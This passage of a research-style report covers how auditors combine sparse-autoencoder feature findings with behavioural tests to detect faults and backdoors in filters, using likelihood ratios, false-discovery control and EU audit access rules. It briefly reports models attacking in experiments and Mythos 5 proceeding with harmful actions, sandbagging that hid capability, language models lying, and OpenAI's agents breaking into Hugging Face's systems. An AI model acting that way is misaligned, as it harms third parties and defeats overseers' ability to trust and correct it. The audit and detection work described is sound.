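The experiment can't show whether Mythos 5 recognised the harm while it was acting. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the models explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. A model might know that an action is harmful and proceed anyway, or it might work this out only when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that activation readings are better evidence on this point than follow-up questions, because the readings come from the moment of action and the verbaliser receives one activation instead of the whole transcript. They concede that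 the verbaliser could still draw inferences of its own. The institute could decide whether Mythos 5 needed tighter containment without resolving this, since the model continued in all the runs with 16 additions, whether or not it had thought about the harm.

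## How can an auditor combine feature findings with behavioural tests?

Anthropic's investigators used judgement to weigh their activation readings against other evidence, and they sometimes disagreed. Auditors can calculate part of this weighing if they know roughly how often each kind of evidence is misleading. They also have to decide what to use features for, which researchers disagree about.

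### Three views of what an audit needs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are worse than other methods at acting on known ones. Building a detector for threats involves a known concept, because someone has to name it before starting. Asking what a filter's wrongly blocked posts have in common is a search for an unknown one. Google DeepMind's negative results came from a task with a known concept, and Peng and colleagues don't rule out using features for such tasks.

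Their main example is the method behind HypotheSAEs. On questions such as what makes people engage with a headline, it produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Researchers also used SAEs to study the human preference data used to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic answers. These findings are about collections of text rather than faults in a classifier, but an auditor with a list of posts and a filter's decisions on them has much the same problem as someone with a list of headlines and clicks.

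Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter. Such an auditor can show that a failure exists by finding an example, but cannot rule one out. With white-box access, the auditor can mount stronger attacks by using gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. The team also wants auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

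The case for white-box access depends little on named features, so poor results for feature labels barely weaken it. Casper and colleagues mention SAEs as one recent approach and acknowledge that tools for interpreting activations are imperfect. In Pando, the attribution methods that beat SAE features also needed white-box access, because they use gradients. In the sandbagging game, training restored the performance that sandbagging had hidden.

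The argument for letting behavioural tests decide an audit's outcome is that a filter affects people only through its decisions. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, propose auditing social media platforms by simulating users and analysing how the algorithms respond. They mainly criticise audits that rely on documents and company statements, not audits that examine activations. Some companies also prefer behavioural tests. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code and gave input/output auditing as its example. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

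### Where the views conflict

These views mostly concern different stages of an audit. For the theatre comment, a feature suggested that asterisks mattered. With white-box access, the auditor could ablate that feature. Counting the harmless posts that the filter blocks because of asterisks would show whether users have a problem. Peng and colleagues similarly recommend that once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers label the data for it directly and test the hypothesis without the activations. A feature that misses half the relevant posts can still suggest the right hypothesis, and the test should expose a wrong one.

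The views do conflict when behavioural tests can't reach the fault or the auditor can't trust the outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how many of the audited model's layers it could access.

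In one task, the networks estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups. More queries and larger networks helped more than access to internals. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, and access to internals was decisive in detecting this. When the networks had to detect lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer rather than none was crucial. More access didn't always help with kinds of lies that weren't in the training data.

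None of these networks used feature names, and the classifiers in the group-treatment task were trained on synthetic data, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a real toxicity filter. But the results suggest that an auditor should ask for more queries before activations if they suspect group bias, and for activations first if they suspect the company of faking its answers.

### Updating the chance of a backdoor

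Likelihood ratios offer a way to combine evidence from features and behaviour. If $F$ means that the model has the fault and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}$$

The left side is the odds of a fault after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

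The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a malware detector has a backdoor, which is odds of 1 to 19. A feature search finds something suspicious in 60% of backdoored detectors and 15% of sound ones, so a suspicious feature has a likelihood ratio of 4. Finding one raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. The auditor then runs a behavioural test that is positive for 70% of backdoored detectors and 1% of sound ones, a ratio of 70. A positive result raises the odds to 280 to 19, or about 94%.

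| Feature search | Behavioural test | Chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious feature | not run | 17% |
| Suspicious feature | positive | 94% |
| Suspicious feature | negative | 6% |
| Nothing suspicious | not run | 2.4% |
| Nothing suspicious | positive | 63% |
| Nothing suspicious | negative | 0.7% |

A feature search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 5% to 2.4%, because the search misses 40% of backdoors. The behavioural test changes the estimate much more. A positive test makes a backdoor more likely than not, even if the feature search found nothing. If the search found a suspicious feature but the test is negative, the chance stays close to the original 5%.

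The arithmetic leaves out one of the main benefits of a feature, which is that it may help the auditor decide what to test. Without a suspected string of bytes, the auditor might not have a behavioural test that detects 70% of backdoors.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two results are independent once we know whether the detector has a backdoor. They might not be, because an unusual but harmless file format could both produce a suspicious feature and make a sound detector fail the behavioural test. If 5% of sound detectors with a suspicious feature failed the test, instead of 1%, the test's ratio would be 14 and the final chance of a backdoor would be 75%.

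The error rates are also hard to establish. An auditor could estimate them from copies of the detector with and without planted backdoors. But even if 20 clean copies produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 14%. At that rate, the behavioural test would have a ratio of only 5, and the two positive results together would give a 51% chance of a backdoor. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean copies with no false alarms. An auditor should therefore report a range and say which error rates are guesses.

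### Why searching creates false leads

The 15% false alarm rate in the example applies to the whole search, not to each feature. Suppose the auditor examines 6,000 features, and each harmless one has a 0.1% chance of looking suspicious by luck. The search will produce about six false alarms on average, and if the features are independent, there is a 99.8% chance of at least one. Almost every detector, sound or not, would then have a "suspicious feature", so finding one would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. To keep the false alarm rate for the whole search at 15%, each feature's rate would have to be about one in 37,000.

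The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of features tested. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across the 6,000 features, an auditor flags a feature only if a harmless one would produce such a strong result less than once in 120,000 tries. This leaves few false leads, but it also misses real faults that leave only moderate evidence.

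An auditor looking for leads can tolerate a few false ones, so it often makes more sense to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for SAE features with a statistical method called knockoffs.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. Software generates it to have the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but without using the outcome that the researcher wants to predict. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to all the originals and copies together and gives each feature a score:

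$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its copy. If the feature tells us nothing about the outcome beyond what the others do, the original and the copy are equally likely to get the larger weight. Strongly negative scores therefore show roughly how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a target false discovery rate $q$, the method uses the smallest cutoff $t$ that satisfies

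$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

and keeps the features that score at least $t$.

Enkhbayar tested 512 features of Pythia-70M for whether they helped predict if a film review was positive or negative. With a target of 10%, the method kept 129, which implies that at most 11 features had equally strong negative scores.

The method limits false discoveries but not misses, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal. The 10% guarantee also depends on generating realistic copies of the features. Enkhbayar modelled the features with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which is a poor fit for SAE features because they are usually zero.

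Knockoffs are better suited to broad questions, such as which common features predict a filter's mistakes, than to finding backdoors. The procedure needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which would probably have excluded a feature for a rare trigger. The formula also can't select fewer than ten features at a 10% target, since 1 divided by the number selected must be at most 0.1. If a shortcut depended on a single feature, the method could select it only alongside at least nine others.

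Testing on fresh data is a simpler protection against false leads. If the auditor retests the six false leads from the first search on new files, again with a 0.1% false alarm rate, the expected number falls to 0.006. Neither fresh data nor knockoffs can show that a feature causes the decision, because a harmless cue that always accompanies the real cause will pass every time.

### From a suspicious feature to a finding

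An auditor who notices the "formatting marks" feature should first write down a falsifiable hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis might be that bolding one word makes the filter block at least one more harmless comment in every hundred, at the forum's threshold of 0.80. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, scope and set of criteria. Without a criterion, almost any difference between two groups of posts can look like confirmation.

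Next, the auditor checks the label by recording when the feature activates on fresh comments, some with bold words, some without them, and some with similar marks such as underscores and bullet points. If the feature also activates on underscores, the label is too narrow and the hypothesis may need to change. The auditor should record that change and test the new hypothesis on comments they did not use to form it.

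The auditor then ablates the feature on wrongly blocked comments and, for comparison, does the same with other features of similar strength. The auditor runs the behavioural test next, even if the scores don't change.

For the behavioural test, the auditor could submit 1,000 new harmless comments twice, once with a word in bold and once in plain text. Suppose the filter blocks 60 of them only in the bold version and ten only in the plain version. Bolding has then caused a net 50 extra blocks, or five per hundred comments (95% confidence interval about 3.4 to 6.6), which is well above the criterion of one. Submitting the same comments with quotation marks around the word would show whether the problem is bold text or any kind of emphasis. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that people outside a company often see behaviour that controlled tests miss, so some comments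 should come from users' appeals.

Ablation and the behavioural test may give conflicting results. If bold text causes extra blocks but ablating the feature doesn't prevent them, the filter has a fault, but the auditor has identified the wrong cause or only part of the right one. If ablation changes the scores but bold text causes no extra blocks, the auditor has learned that the feature affects the filter's scores but hasn't found the suspected fault.

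The auditor should report how many features they searched, how many leads they followed and which ones failed. If they test 20 false leads, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A reader who hears only about that one will be misled.

### What access EU law gives auditors

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to have an independent audit every year. The platform hires the auditor but may not influence the audit methods. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the rules for these audits, which can cover content moderation systems.

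Under Article 5, the platform must give the auditor access to all data necessary for the audit and to its IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises. It must also help the auditor run tests. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, so an auditor who wants them would have to argue that they are necessary data for a particular question. The company could argue that behavioural tests are enough.

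The rules support much of the procedure above. Auditors must design their tests and criteria before they begin, and describe them and any later changes in the audit report. Auditors must also test algorithmic systems if they have reasonable doubts about compliance. The regulation's introductory text recommends tests, including adversarial ones, in simulated environments and on the live service.

Auditors in the earliest audits made little use of the access they already had. Solarova and colleagues examined the 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform could tell minors from adults, but published no accuracy figures or method. TikTok's auditors admitted that they couldn't get enough evidence about changes to the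 recommender system, and reached a negative conclusion. The study didn't cover moderation filters, and companies' confidential annexes may contain more detail. Still, better use of existing access might improve these audits more than feature labels would.

The AI Act gives the European Commission much deeper access, though only to general-purpose AI models. According to its *Article 92* page, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, this access may include source code, model weights, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. That appears to cover reading activations and ablating features. The Commission can request as much access as the company's own employees have, and can appoint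 independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Private auditors don't have these powers, which also don't cover a small toxicity classifier or malware detector that isn't a general-purpose model. If a platform builds its filter on a general-purpose model, the Commission could examine the model, but that wouldn't be an audit of the filter.

Other outside evaluators mostly depend on what companies offer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as still highly limited. Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,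 three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

### When the vendor supplies the labels

A platform that buys its filter from another company usually has the filter's scores and its own logs, but not the activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this grey-box access. The vendor might add a few feature names to each decision, such as "threat of violence", but it would also choose the SAE, word the labels and decide which features the customer sees.

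A company's explanations can be wrong even when it doesn't intend to mislead. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok, which explained some of its recommendations by telling users "You commented on similar videos". TikTok gave this explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Reassuring labels from a vendor are weak evidence because a vendor with a faulty filter would probably supply them too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 98% of vendors with sound filters and 95% of vendors with backdoored ones supply only harmless-looking labels. These labels would then lower the chance of a backdoor only from 5% to 4.9%. An embarrassing label is stronger evidence, since a vendor has little reason to invent one.

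Labels can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) asked a small language model to write audit reports on 60 passages from AI policies. Yoo also gave it evidence from the internals of another model that had processed the same passage, including SAE labels. The auditor model cited 93% of the labels. When Yoo swapped in evidence from a different passage without telling the model, it cited 96%.

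Of the 60 reports with swapped evidence, 39 seriously misused the evidence but still got high marks for correctness from human reviewers, because the auditor could still read the passage itself. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The task was a hard test of SAE labels, because a policy passage can be understood without them. A stronger auditor might also notice the swap. But a company that uses a language model to write its audit reports could easily copy Yoo's control by attaching labels from the wrong posts to some cases and counting how often the reports cite them.

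To check the feature labels, an auditor should ask the vendor for a way to submit new posts and see every feature's activation, not just a selection. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let auditors run white-box methods on a model without being able to copy its weights, which would partly address the vendor's concern about trade secrets. In audits under the Digital Services Act, the platform must also help the auditor get necessary information from its contractors.

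If the vendor refuses, the auditor can still test what the labels imply. For example, if the vendor's tool attributes a high score to formatting, deleting the formatting should lower the score. The auditor can try this on a few hundred posts, using both the live service and any test environment the vendor provides, because the two may run different filters. If the scores hardly change, the auditor should stop relying on that label, whatever the reason.
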